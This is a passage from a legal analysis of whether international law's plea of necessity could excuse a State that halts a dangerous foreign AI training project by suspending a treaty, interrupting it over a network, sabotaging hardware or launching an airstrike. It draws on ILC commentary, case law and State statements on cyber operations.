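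The Commission's commentary supports him. In paragraph 21, the Commission wrote that Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that the primary obligations already regulate, and it named the rules on force as a particularly important example. It added that considerations like those behind necessity may play a part, but that lawyers should take them into account when formulating and interpreting those obligations. On this view, a State that wants to strike the laboratory must find permission in the law on force.

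In 1980, Ago and the Commission had been more cautious. They did not think that the Charter's express exception for self-defence "logically or necessarily" excluded necessity in all circumstances. Logically, this is right. If a park bans vehicles except ambulances, it does not strictly follow that a driver is forbidden to swerve onto the grass to avoid a child, because whoever wrote the rule may never have thought of that kind of emergency.

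Arimatsu similarly argues that the drafters of the UN Charter in 1945 assumed any large-scale armed attack would involve a State, so they did not provide for one by an independent group. They can hardly have considered a privately built machine that endangers other countries by accident.

But the Charter does provide for dangers without an attacker. Under Article 39, the Security Council can act against any "threat to the peace", even if nobody has broken the law. Arimatsu herself notes that the Council has found such threats in civil wars with effects across borders, in terrorism and in the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A laboratory on the verge of causing a catastrophe could qualify, and the Council could authorise a strike on it.

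The acting State's main objection would be that a host State with a permanent seat on the Council could veto the authorisation. This is a serious defect in a body responsible for preventing disasters, but the founders of the United Nations accepted it when they gave the permanent members a veto, knowing that they would use it to protect themselves. If necessity allowed a State to use force whenever the Council was deadlocked, the veto would lose much of its effect, and other permanent members could use the same excuse.

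Agius finds support for the plea in the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Israel's wall. She reasons that the Court would not have considered necessity on its merits if the Charter excluded the plea. Kajtár answers that building the wall was not a use of force, and that Israel did not regard it as one. In its discussion of necessity, the Court also questioned, without deciding, whether a State could invoke the plea against treaties with their own emergency clauses. The same doubt would apply to the Charter, which has its own rules for emergencies.

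Kajtár's remaining objection is that Article 25 is a secondary rule and so cannot decide whether a State may use force, which is a question for the primary rules. Stated this way, the objection is too broad. Every circumstance precluding wrongfulness excuses conduct that some primary rule prohibits, so the distinction alone would also rule out necessity as an excuse for unpaid debts and broken trade agreements.

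The objection is much stronger when confined to the primary rules on the use of force. States have already debated when an emergency justifies force, and the Charter records what they agreed. A tribunal that used Article 25 to reach a different result would be overruling that agreement. Read this way, the objection is another reason to think that the Charter excludes the plea by implication.

Arimatsu concedes most of this, writing that even if lesser force can be separated from aggression, it "remains hugely problematic" to argue that a plea of necessity for force survived the Charter. She then asks whether necessity could return as an exception within the primary rules. Such an exception would require new law, so it would not help a State that has to defend its strike under existing law. The fourth premise is therefore the weakest.

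### Humanitarian intervention and Belgium's two pleas

Lawyers have already had a very similar argument about humanitarian intervention, the use of force to save people in another country from mass killing. The intervening State acts without the consent of that country's government or the authority of the Security Council. It claims that saving many lives outweighs a breach of sovereignty, and a State acting against the laboratory would claim the same.

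When the Commission was completing the ILC Articles, the Netherlands proposed adding humanitarian intervention as a separate circumstance precluding wrongfulness. Crawford replied in 2001 that the Articles did not deal with the primary rules on force, and that cases without their own provision could be judged by the criteria for necessity. Laursen and Johnstone took the second point as a sign that the plea remained open. Kajtár calls the reply evasive and prefers Crawford's 1999 report, which explains his position more fully.

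Crawford argued in 1999 that the article on necessity would not regulate humanitarian intervention. He reasoned that if State practice supports a right of humanitarian intervention, the intervention is lawful and needs no excuse. If State practice does not support such a right, there is no reason to treat the intervention differently from other unlawful force.

The second half of the dilemma is less convincing than the first. Necessity is meant to excuse conduct that the ordinary rules prohibit, so the lack of a right to intervene does not rule out an excuse. Crawford's conclusion also depends on the assumption that the rules on force leave no room for an excuse from outside them. He could assume this because he considered Articles 2(4) and 51 peremptory, but someone who rejects the assumption can also reject his conclusion.

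In its final commentary, the Commission adopted his result, stating that the lawfulness of a forcible humanitarian intervention without authority under the Charter "is not covered by article 25". It is then difficult to see why the article should cover a missile fired at a laboratory. Governments that intervene to stop a massacre can usually point to killings that have already begun, whereas a State that strikes a laboratory would be acting on a prediction.

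The parallel also shows how the law could change. If governments widely accepted that a State may destroy a facility to prevent a global catastrophe, a new exception to the prohibition of force could in time emerge. Kajtár regards the prohibition as peremptory, so he stresses that the threshold for such a change is extremely high. Someone who believes that only the prohibition of aggression is peremptory would require less, but still much more than scholarly proposals.

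States have very rarely relied on necessity to justify force. Kajtár counts only two instances since 1945, both by Belgium.

In July 1960 Belgium sent troops into the Congo, less than two weeks after the country had become independent from it. The Congolese army had mutinied and Belgian residents were in danger. Belgium told the Security Council that its intervention was necessary. The Council discussed the matter at several meetings but, according to the Commission's commentary, did not address the plea of necessity as such. The episode shows that a government has used the argument, but it provides almost no evidence of whether other governments accepted it.

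The second plea came during NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which the alliance had begun over the treatment of Kosovo's Albanian population. Yugoslavia sued Belgium and other NATO members at the International Court of Justice. At the hearings in May, Belgium argued mainly that the bombing was a lawful humanitarian intervention, and it pleaded necessity in the alternative.

Yugoslavia argued that some elements of necessity were missing, and that the plea could not in any event excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. It had no doubt that Article 2(4) was such a norm. The Court never ruled on these arguments, because in 2004 it found that it had no jurisdiction over the case.

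Two pleas by the same State, 39 years apart and without a ruling on either, are a weak basis for a rule of custom. The silence of other governments is harder to interpret. Arimatsu observes that States have consistently invoked self-defence for their uses of force, even when necessity would have suited the facts better, as in many rescues of citizens abroad. A government that claims self-defence asserts a right, whereas a plea of necessity implies that its conduct would otherwise be wrongful. Governments may prefer self-defence simply because it sounds better. This would explain why States rarely plead necessity for force, but a new exception would still need State practice to support it.

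### An airstrike on the laboratory

Data centres have now been attacked, although during a war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. A third facility, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, perhaps by a nearby drone strike. Iranian State television claimed that the purpose was to identify the role of the data centres in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities.

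This explanation concerns an enemy's possible use of the facilities in an armed conflict, not an accidental danger from the computing itself, so it is not a plea of necessity. A broadcast is also not a government's formal legal position, so it does not settle whether Iran or any other State invoked necessity elsewhere. The explanation is therefore no precedent for a State that wants to stop a hazardous project in peacetime.

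The attacks caused fires and power failures, and people in the Emirates lost access to banking and other services that ran on Amazon's cloud. The facilities there were still not working normally on 11 March. If the laboratory shared a data centre with banks or hospitals, even one accurate missile could do harm far beyond the project. If the Security Council or a court applied the gravity test to such a strike, it would have to count that harm.

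Just Security also explains that operators often keep copies of data in several facilities, so that losing one does not interrupt a service. This could defeat a narrow strike. Suppose the laboratory stores copies of its system in three other cities. The missile would destroy one copy and delay the project until engineers loaded another. To end the danger, the acting State might have to bomb all four sites. That would look much more like aggression, which necessity cannot excuse under Article 26.

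The law of armed conflict is a further obstacle, which the four premises do not address. An airstrike on another State would probably begin an international armed conflict, as Just Security concludes that Iran's bombardment did with the Emirates and Bahrain, and that law would then govern the attack. It allows a State to attack an object only if the object makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. On the prevailing view, an attacker in doubt must treat the object as civilian.

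A laboratory that trains a commercial system for civilian customers makes no such contribution. A strike on it would violate the ban on attacking civilian objects, however dangerous the laboratory may be. Necessity could not excuse this violation, because the law of armed conflict excludes the plea unless one of its own rules provides for it. If the host State's armed forces used the same servers, the data centre could become a military objective. The acting State would then have a better legal case for bombing a laboratory with military ties than for bombing a purely civilian one that posed the same risk.

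Article 25's balance of interests would also work against an airstrike, particularly if the host State had nuclear weapons. Take again the project with a 10% chance of killing one million people, an expected loss of 100,000 lives. Suppose, with more invented figures, that a strike would remove that risk entirely but has a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 50 million people. The expected loss with the strike is:

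0.01 × 50,000,000 = 500,000 lives

On these numbers, the strike would make matters five times worse, even though it would almost certainly succeed without a war. If the host State had no nuclear weapons and the catastrophe were certain, the strike could easily be the better option. The prohibition of force does not depend on such estimates, for good reason. The acting State would have to judge quickly how a rival would react and what an untested machine would do, and would have a strong incentive to underestimate the risk of war.

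In the strongest case for the acting State, a single missile would destroy the only copy of the system in an isolated, empty building, and catastrophe would be certain without the strike. The State could plausibly argue that the strike is not aggression. It would be harder to argue that the prohibition of lesser force is not peremptory. The State would probably still lose, because the Charter leaves emergencies of this kind to the Security Council and because the building would remain a civilian object. To strike lawfully, it would need either the Council's authorisation or the host State's consent, and a strike by consent would also have to comply with the host State's own duties towards its people.

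This reasoning applies to the other measures only where they amount to force. States disagree about when a cyber operation amounts to force, but an interruption that damages nothing is much less likely to count than an operation that burns out the hardware. If the interruption is not force, neither the ban on aggression nor the Charter's rules on force would prevent the acting State from pleading necessity for it.

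## Interference short of force

An acting State that rules out an airstrike has three measures left: suspending a technology treaty, interrupting the training over a network, and destroying the hardware with a cyber operation. It is fairly easy to determine whether suspending the treaty would breach an obligation, but governments disagree about what international law forbids one State to do inside another's computers.

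### Suspending the treaty

If the treaty obliges the acting State to supply chips and share research, a serious breach by the host State could entitle the acting State to stop doing so under the general law of treaties. A fundamental change of circumstances could also entitle it to stop, but the International Court of Justice applies this ground very strictly. In the Danube case, Hungary argued that new environmental knowledge had changed the circumstances, and the Court replied that the 1977 treaty was flexible enough to accommodate such developments.

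An export ban can also breach a State's international obligations even where no technology treaty exists. Members of the World Trade Organization have agreed not to ban exports to one another, subject to several exceptions, including one for a State's essential security interests in war or another international emergency.

Cutting off trade is not a use of force. The International Law Association's *Final Report on Aggression and the Use of Force* (2018) notes that the drafters of the UN Charter rejected proposals to count economic pressure as force. Cutting off trade is usually not an unlawful intervention either. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo as one.

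### Entering a foreign network

A warship that enters another State's waters to carry out an operation there without permission infringes that State's sovereignty. Governments do not agree that the same is true of an official who enters a foreign computer network from a desk at home. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, divides their positions into three camps. The middle one follows the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 restatement of the law by a group of experts whom a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre brought together. Applied to the laboratory, the positions look like this:

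| View of sovereignty in cyberspace | Who holds it | Interrupting the training | Destroying the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access by a State is a breach | France, the African Union | Breach | Breach |
| Only physical damage, lost functionality or interference with governmental functions is a breach | Tallinn Manual 2.0, Japan, most Western States | Disputed | Breach |
| No separate rule of sovereignty has yet emerged | United Kingdom | No breach of sovereignty | No breach of sovereignty, though other rules apply |
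| No clear position | United States | Open | Open |

Under the middle view, the legal status of the interruption is unclear because supporters have not settled how much functionality must be lost. In *The Plea of Necessity*, Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) treat permanent loss as a clear case and consider the threshold below it unsettled. A laboratory that resumes work on the same machines after three weeks has lost time but no equipment. If the operation also permanently erased six months of training, the host State would have a much stronger argument.

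Kurosaki thinks customary law is moving towards the strictest view, because the African Union speaks for 55 States and governments everywhere have begun to treat AI infrastructure as a national asset. He concedes, however, that custom depends on the practice of the States most affected, not on a majority vote. The United States and Britain are surely among those States, and neither has accepted the strict view, so it is too early to call it settled law.

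Kurosaki's main point is that States with strong intelligence services have kept the threshold for a breach high, or avoided defining it, to protect their own operations abroad, and so have left their AI laboratories with little legal protection against the same methods. An acting State has a similar problem. If it defends the interruption by denying that sovereignty forbids it, every other government may use that argument against the acting State's own laboratories. A plea of necessity carries less of this risk, because the State accepts the rule and claims an exception for one emergency.

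### The British minesweepers

The Corfu Channel case shows that a State can breach another's sovereignty by removing a real danger. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. An international mine clearance board wanted the channel swept again, subject to Albania's consent. Albania refused to let British ships sweep its waters, but the Royal Navy did so on 12 and 13 November and cut 22 mines loose.

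Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that its minesweeping was a lawful intervention to secure the mines as evidence before anyone removed them, and also an act of self-help. The Court rejected both arguments and held unanimously that the sweep had violated Albania's sovereignty. It regarded the supposed right of intervention as a "policy of force" that powerful States had abused in the past and would find easiest to use in future.

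In the same judgment, the judges held Albania responsible for the explosions because it must have known about the minefield and had warned nobody. They treated Albania's failures as extenuating circumstances for Britain, but not as a justification, and the only remedy they gave Albania was a declaration that Britain had acted unlawfully.

A State that interrupts a dangerous system in another State cannot argue that the danger means it infringed no right. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), Britain's unauthorised minesweeping in Albanian waters was a breach even though no State had a right to leave mines in an international shipping route. The analogy is closest for an agent who physically enters a laboratory. For remote access, it depends on whether the rule for territory also applies to networks, which Britain now doubts.

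The Corfu Channel case is much weaker authority against the plea of necessity. Britain did not invoke the plea and would have struggled to, since its ships could have stayed out of the channel and its declared purpose was to collect evidence. The judges did not have to decide whether necessity would have excused sweeping the mines if they had been about to drift into a crowded harbour.

### Coercion and the ban on intervention

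A State must also not intervene in another State's affairs. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that intervention is prohibited when it concerns a matter that the other State may decide freely and when it uses coercion. A State may clearly decide freely whether to let a domestic company train an AI system, at least as long as no international duty limits that choice, so the dispute would be about whether the intervening State used coercion.

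On a narrow definition, a State coerces another by pressing it to change a decision, so an interruption that the host government never notices is not coercion. On a wider definition, depriving the other State of control over the matter is enough. The British Attorney General took roughly this wider approach in 2022. Under it, a government could argue that another State coerced it by disabling a project it had permitted, because its permission no longer had any effect.

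If the acting State tells the host government that the interruptions will continue until the laboratory closes, it is using coercion on either definition. Such a warning might also help to prove, though, that the State tried to resolve the matter openly. The State would be safer asking for a pause and offering tests before it takes any measure than issuing demands while the measure is in progress.

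### Stuxnet and the threshold of force

A cyber operation may also breach the prohibition on the use of force. According to the International Law Association, lawyers generally read the Charter's prohibition as covering armed or physical force. The Tallinn Manual treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would qualify as a use of force. Under this test, it makes no difference whether a State destroys a machine with explosives or with software.

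The usual example is Stuxnet, malicious software that became public in 2010. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, by common estimates about 1,000. Arimatsu and Schmitt attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it. Few lawyers would have hesitated to call it force if saboteurs had smashed the machines by hand, and many say the same of Stuxnet. But Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen point out in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024) that no State has called Stuxnet a use of force.

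Iran's silence is only limited evidence that the prohibition of force was not breached. The International Law Association warns that a State may have political reasons not to allege such a breach, and gives the example of France's bombing of the *Rainbow Warrior* in a New Zealand harbour, which killed a man. Iran had similar reasons, since an accusation would have drawn attention to the damage and put pressure on its government to retaliate.

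The disagreement extends beyond this incident. In *Prohibited Force*, Pobjie finds uncertainty among States, scholars and judges about what counts as force. In the book's foreword, Claus Kreß lists open questions, including whether force must reach a minimum gravity, whether it must have a physical effect or at least the potential for one, how directly the effect must follow, and whether the State must have intended it. The International Law Association found no conclusive evidence for or against a minimum gravity requirement.

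Each of these points could affect whether an operation against the laboratory's hardware counts as force. If the operation ruins five processors out of 50,000, a minimum gravity requirement would exclude it. If it leaves the processors intact but permanently unusable, a strict requirement of physical damage would exclude it, although Arimatsu and Schmitt accept that permanently disabling a system can be force. If it only switches off the cooling and the machines then overheat, the host State would have to show that the damage followed directly enough from the operation.

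Pobjie proposes treating force as a type with several typical elements, not all of which must be present, and weighing them together in each case. This resembles how lawyers already argue about borderline incidents, and it makes their reasons easier to compare. But a government cannot use it to determine in advance whether its operation will count as force, and Kreß notes that Pobjie does not claim it will always produce an indisputable answer.

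Good intentions would not help the acting State here. The Charter prohibits force "against the territorial integrity or political independence" of a State, and some governments have argued that force with a benign purpose is therefore allowed. The International Law Association rejects this reading, because the drafters added those words to reassure weaker States, not to narrow the prohibition.

Classifying an operation as force also affects how the victim may respond. The United States rejects the Nicaragua judgment's distinction between armed attacks and lesser uses of force, and holds that any unlawful use of force entitles the victim to respond with force. If the laboratory were American, the United States could therefore claim a right to respond militarily to a foreign operation that burned out the laboratory's hardware.

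### Two proposals for sabotage

The debate on AI strategy already includes interference with a rival's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a State that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance to face preventive sabotage by its rivals. They argue that this prospect will deter such bids, much as the prospect of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attack, and call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They describe a ladder of escalation from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

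Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a strategy paper, not a legal argument, and the sabotage they predict would often fail the test in Article 25. In their account, a State can expect sabotage "if *any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk", but such a belief does not establish a peril. They also treat two dangers alike: a rival may lose control of its system, or it may keep control and become overwhelmingly powerful. Only the first matches the laboratory example, in which an accident threatens everyone. A State that feared the second might still claim that its survival was at stake, but it would have to prove what the rival would do with its advantage, and a tribunal would suspect it of protecting its own standing among States.

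Threatening force as a deterrent can also be unlawful. The UN Charter prohibits threats of force as well as its use, and the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. A government that announced it would bomb a rival's data centre if training continued could therefore breach the Charter even if it never attacked. A threat to suspend a treaty or interrupt a network would not fall under this rule, although it could amount to coercion.

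Corn and Jensen ask whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI. They conclude that China's research is extremely unlikely to count as force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. They also conclude that in most cases the research is not a prohibited intervention, which largely rules out countermeasures. But they think a carefully designed operation against the data could stay below the threshold of force, avoid coercion and so break no rule. They add that they are not advocating such an operation.

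If they are right, a State could disrupt the laboratory without an emergency or a plea of necessity. This depends heavily on the dispute over sovereignty. In their summary for the Lieber Institute, Corn and Jensen test sabotage against the rules on force and intervention and compare it to espionage, which no rule forbids as such. France and the African Union would object that unauthorised access is itself a breach. Even Kurosaki's middle camp might object to an operation that left the system permanently impaired. A State would be unwise to assume that no rule forbids the operation, because many of those who might judge its conduct believe that one does.

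### What governments say about necessity in cyberspace

Several governments have accepted that the plea applies to cyber operations. Norway gave the most useful example in 2021. If someone uses infrastructure in a third country for an unlawful cyber operation against a State, the targeted State may under certain conditions disrupt or destroy the operation, even though this violates the third country's sovereignty. The targeted State does not have to attribute the attack to a government first. Norway also wrote that the peril may be "cyber in nature or not", which could include an accident.

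Lahmann (2023), in *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*, illustrates Norway's position with an invented case. Malicious software causes dangerous pressure changes in a Norwegian gas pipeline, which is likely to burst within hours. Specialists trace the software to a server near Moscow but cannot tell who owns it. Norway could destroy the server under the plea of necessity without proving that Russia was responsible for the attack or had neglected a duty to stop it.

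Sweden was more reserved in 2022. It accepted the plea in cyberspace "under certain strict conditions" but added that necessity would excuse a breach only rarely, and it gave no example of a case that would qualify. The two positions are compatible, since Norway also speaks of exceptional situations.

CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a page kept by the cyber defence centre behind the Tallinn Manual, collects these statements and those of six other governments. Germany's 2021 statement is the most detailed. Germany identifies an essential interest either by the infrastructure under threat or by the kind of harm, and holds that protecting citizens from serious physical harm always qualifies. The more important the interest is to a State's basic functioning, the lower Germany would set the threshold for a grave peril. This would help a State that fears for its population, but it lowers only the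 required severity of the harm, and the State would still need as much proof that the harm is coming.

The Netherlands stated in 2019 that the plea of necessity could justify "deploying offensive cyber capabilities against another state". It counts the power grid, the water supply and the banking system as essential interests. Its examples of sufficiently serious consequences are the loss of virtually the entire internet and severe shocks to the financial markets, so the harm need not be physical. It also requires that the threat be imminent and objectively verifiable, and that the State invoking the plea suspend its obligation only temporarily. A three-week interruption fits that last condition, but destroying hardware fits it less well because the damage remains after the emergency ends.

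The Czech Republic also accepts non-physical damage and would let a State act before it has calculated the total damage. France "does not rule out" pleading necessity in response to a cyberattack below the level of an armed attack, provided that its own measures remain peaceful and do not seriously harm a vital interest of the other State. Japan simply refers to the conditions of Article 25, and Switzerland says that the narrow exceptions in the law of State responsibility may apply to cyber operations.

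Nearly all of these governments had attackers in mind. Germany refers to malicious operations, France to a cyberattack, and Norway's example begins with an unlawful act. None of them mentions a lawful research project that might go wrong. Extending the plea to such a project is logical, because the general wording of the Norwegian, Czech and Japanese statements covers it and the plea does not depend on anyone being at fault. But a government that accepted the plea against hackers has not thereby agreed that other States may shut down its companies' data centres.

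CCDCOE's collection contains no statement on necessity from the United States, China, Russia or the United Kingdom. These governments, which have the greatest ability to disrupt a foreign laboratory, have thus contributed least to public support for the plea in cyberspace. The missing entries do not prove that they oppose the plea or have never discussed it. Britain did object to the draft article on necessity in 1998, because the provision "would be open to very serious abuse across the whole range of international relations".

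### Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual

Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual accepts the plea, allowing a State to respond to a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, whether or not the peril is cyber in nature, if this is the only way to protect that interest. The Manual represents only the views of its experts, but governments and lawyers use it widely. Arimatsu and Schmitt also rely on the Manual, of which Schmitt was the general editor.

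The experts set a high threshold for a grave peril, which must threaten to destroy the interest or make it largely dysfunctional. They were more lenient about timing, and would treat the peril as imminent if a State has reliable intelligence of a coming attack and will lose its chance to prevent it by waiting. An acting State could argue that the start of the training is its last chance to prevent a catastrophe. That would explain why it could not wait, but the State would still have to prove that the catastrophe would follow.

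Some of the experts believed that necessity could justify limited force where a State would otherwise have no remedy, while others recognised only self-defence and Security Council authorisation as grounds for using force. A majority thought that a State must accept an offer of lawful assistance that would remove the danger, but a minority would have considered only the State's own capabilities. The majority's view is closer to the International Law Commission's commentary and would require the acting State to ask friendly governments for help before it breaks into a network.

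Lahmann suggests that a government should prepare an emergency plan that moves step by step from its own defences to measures abroad, and should normally notify the other State before intruding. He would give a government that follows such a plan the benefit of the doubt, even if a later inquiry finds that a milder step would have worked. This is a sensible way to limit hindsight in a crisis that unfolds within hours. The acting State has more time when a laboratory trains a system for months, so it deserves less leeway in that case.

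Hendrycks and colleagues likewise want States to make their escalation ladder known, to avoid misunderstandings. Their ladder would count for little under Lahmann's approach, because it starts with espionage and covert sabotage. They also discuss using the threat of sabotage to encourage inspections and other forms of transparency. A plea of necessity would require States to start with requests and inspections and use sabotage only if those fail.

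### Countermeasures and the duty to prevent harm

If the host State had already committed a wrongful act, the acting State would not have to prove a grave and imminent peril or a lack of alternatives to justify a countermeasure. Arimatsu and Schmitt stress that countermeasures cannot be anticipatory, whereas the purpose of invoking necessity may be to act before the harm occurs.

The host State's most likely wrongful act is a failure to control the laboratory. Under Corfu Channel, a State must not knowingly let its territory be used against other States' rights. Germany applies this duty to private cyber operations. Israel has denied that the duty exists in cyberspace, because it sees only voluntary cooperation there and no practice that States follow as a legal obligation. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, most other States that have taken a firm position disagree with Israel. Even in those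 States' view, the duty concerns harmful operations that a government knows about. The host government knows about the laboratory but does not believe it will hurt anyone.

Druzin and colleagues derive a duty to regulate AI from precaution and the right to life, which would require more of the State where the project is located. In their account, existing laws do not fulfil this duty. The European Union's AI Act bans systems with unacceptable risks but does not directly address human extinction, and neither does the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. If Druzin and colleagues are right, the acting State would have a wrongful act to respond to almost wherever the project was located.

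The same problem makes it difficult to base countermeasures on their duty. If nearly every government is in breach, the acting State probably is too, and the host State could fairly point this out. The duty is also a general one to regulate, so a host government that licensed and inspected the laboratory might have complied, even if the acting State considered its safety rules too weak. Finally, China has signed but never ratified the main UN treaty that protects the right to life, so the acting State would have to show that China owed the same duty to foreigners under customary law.

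The International Court of Justice gave a firmer basis in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, which confirmed that customary law obliges States to use all means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate system. This duty covers private companies under their control. A State must exercise due diligence, and the care it owes depends on the probability and severity of the harm. The wrongful act is the failure to take proper care, not the emission of greenhouse gases as such.

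The due diligence test suits an uncertain catastrophe much better than Article 25 does. A 10% chance of a million deaths is not "certain and inevitable", but a government that did nothing about it would hardly be showing due diligence. But the opinion concerns the environment, where the judges could rely on decades of treaties and practice. The duty would easily cover an AI accident that poisoned a river, but it would cover one that disabled hospitals only if a court drew on the older and broader duty in the Corfu Channel judgment.

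Under Article 14(3) of the ILC Articles, a State breaches a duty to prevent a given event only when the event occurs. If the host State's only duty were to prevent the catastrophe, the acting State could not take countermeasures until the catastrophe had happened. But a State breaches a duty to take care, such as a duty to assess a dangerous project, regulate it or warn its neighbours, as soon as it should have acted and did not. In the pulp mill case of 2010, the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its duty to inform and negotiate, although Argentina had not proved that the mill caused harmful pollution. The acting State should therefore identify a specific omission, such as a refused assessment or a missing warning, rather than simply accuse the host State of allowing a risk.

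Even with a proven omission, not every measure would qualify as a countermeasure. A countermeasure must aim to make the host State comply. Suspending a treaty until the government orders a safety assessment serves this purpose. Secretly interrupting the training does not, because a government can hardly respond to pressure it does not know about. Countermeasures should also be reversible as far as possible, which counts against destroying hardware. Proportionality is harder to judge when the only injury so far is a risk, although the ILC Articles allow a tribunal to consider the gravity of the breach as well as the damage.

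States that are not themselves in danger face a further restriction, because governments disagree on whether they may take countermeasures on another State's behalf. If a small country in danger asked a more capable one to act for it, Estonia would consider such countermeasures lawful, but France would not.

### Treaty, network and hardware

Suspending the treaty is the easiest measure to excuse legally. It involves no intrusion, the parties can resume performance later, and the Danube judgment confirms that the plea applies to treaty obligations. But suspension may achieve nothing if the laboratory already has its chips, and it would then fail the requirement that the measure be the only way to protect the interest. The plea would be strongest if the training depended on supplies that only the acting State could provide. If the host State has neglected a duty of care, the acting State would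 do better to justify the suspension as a countermeasure, because it could then rely on much weaker evidence of the peril.

The plea is most promising where a State interrupts the training over the network. On some views of sovereignty, this breaches no obligation. On stricter views, a brief interruption is a limited breach, roughly the kind that Norway and the Netherlands would excuse in an emergency. The acting State would have to ask for a pause first unless a warning would defeat the measure, keep unrelated services running, and stop as soon as the danger had passed or the host government had agreed to effective tests. The main obstacle would still be proving the peril, and for most projects the plea would probably fail on that point.

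Destroying the hardware through a cyber operation will usually be unlawful. It infringes sovereignty on every view that treats sovereignty as a rule in cyberspace, and substantial physical damage probably makes it a use of force, open to the same objections as the airstrike. If the damage is too small to count as force, the acting State must still explain why interrupting the training would not have been enough. Where several measures are about equally likely to succeed, Arimatsu and Schmitt would allow only the least harmful. If it is unclear whether a measure would seriously harm the host State, they would resolve the doubt against the acting State. The plea might succeed if the operation disabled a few machines that served only the dangerous project, caused no wider harm, and was the only effective way left to stop the training.

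## What a successful plea changes and who decides

Suppose the acting State used the network to interrupt the training for three weeks, and a tribunal accepts its plea of necessity. The State then avoids the full reparation that normally follows a breach. Under Article 27 of the ILC Articles, however, it must comply with its obligation again once the necessity has passed, and it may still have to compensate the host State for material loss.

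### When the interference must stop

A successful plea suspends an obligation without ending it. In the Danube case, the Court wrote that a treaty may be "dormant" during the emergency, but the duty to perform it revives as soon as the emergency ends. Arbitrators had long treated debts the same way. As Manton recounts, an umpire in 1905 excused Venezuela for not paying a French railway company while war had emptied its treasury, but held that it still had to pay when it could.

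Under Article 27, the duty applies again "if and to the extent" that the emergency has passed, so a State that can comply in part must do so. If the interruption also blocked a weather model on the same servers, the acting State must unblock that model once its technicians can separate the two systems, even if the dangerous system stays offline.

Halting the training does not always end the peril, because the laboratory could restart the next morning or might already have stored a dangerous version. The acting State could then continue to interfere only if it proved that the remaining danger was also grave and imminent. If the host State agreed to a three-month halt and let inspectors confirm it, the acting State would have to leave the network. If tests showed after ten days that the system was harmless, the acting State would have to leave at once, but the plea could still cover those ten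 days if the earlier evidence had clearly established a peril.

If the acting State had suspended a technology treaty, it would have to resume deliveries. But if it had destroyed the host State's processors, the renewed duty to respect that State's sovereignty would not restore them, and the host State could obtain only money.

### Who pays for the lost weeks

Suppose the interruption costs the laboratory $2 million a day. The peril ends after 21 days, but the acting State stays in the network for 35. It has no defence for the last 14 days and owes full reparation for them, including $28 million in compensation. Article 27 leaves open who bears the $42 million lost in the first 21 days.

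The International Law Commission expected the States concerned to agree on compensation between themselves. Manton doubts that leaving it to them will help much when they disagree about the plea itself. The laboratory would normally have no claim, because the acting State owes the duty not to intrude to the host State. The host State would have to claim compensation for the laboratory's loss and could then pass the money on. Foreign investors could bring claims directly if an investment treaty allows it.

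Older authorities mostly favour payment. Grotius required restitution where possible. In the case of the *Neptune*, Pinkney, one of the commissioners, thought Britain would have owed compensation even if its plea had been valid. He wrote that Britain might perhaps force neutral merchants to sell their cargo, but not on worse terms than they could have obtained elsewhere. In the Danube case, Hungary, which would have had to pay, accepted such a duty (judgment, paragraph 48), although this was a concession by one party and not a ruling.

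The tribunals in the Argentine cases disagreed about whether a State that successfully pleads necessity must still pay compensation. The CMS tribunal considered that Argentina would have owed compensation even if its plea had succeeded. It treated Article 27 as the source of that duty, but the annulment committee pointed out that the article only leaves the question open. The tribunal hearing the gas company BG's claim also thought that necessity would not release Argentina from paying compensation under the treaty. In the energy company EDF's case, the tribunal held that Argentina should have paid "at some reasonable point in time" for measures taken during any arguable period of necessity. The LG&E tribunal held that the investors had to bear the losses from the emergency.

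Counting these awards would exaggerate the support for compensation. The three tribunals that favoured it had all rejected Argentina's plea, so they were discussing a hypothetical case. Only the LG&E tribunal accepted Argentina's defence, and it denied compensation. But Manton points out that the tribunal mixed the customary plea with the treaty's emergency clause, so it is unclear which rule led to that result.

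The better argument for payment is one of principle. The Commission warned in its commentary that a State could otherwise shift the cost of protecting its own interests onto an innocent State. This matters especially if the acting State is also a competitor, because a government that must pay for every day of delay has less reason to prolong an interruption that helps its own companies, although money would not restore the host State's lead.

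However, a guarantee of full compensation could make the host State careless. Manton imagines a fire in one State that threatens a nuclear plant across the border. If the neighbour sends in firefighters without permission, the State where the fire is burning may have to bear some or all of the damage they cause, depending on how much it contributed to the emergency. In 1980 Roberto Ago likewise thought that full compensation would be right in some cases and none in others. A host State that had ignored repeated warnings would therefore have a weaker claim than one that had inspected the laboratory carefully, even if neither had broken a rule.

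The size of the loss also depends on what would have happened without the interference. The Sempra tribunal, which held Argentina liable, remarked that the investor would not have "merrily sailed through" the economic crisis even if the government had kept its promises. By the same reasoning, if the training was certain to destroy the laboratory, a three-week interruption caused the laboratory no loss. Stronger proof of the peril would therefore reduce the compensation the acting State owes.

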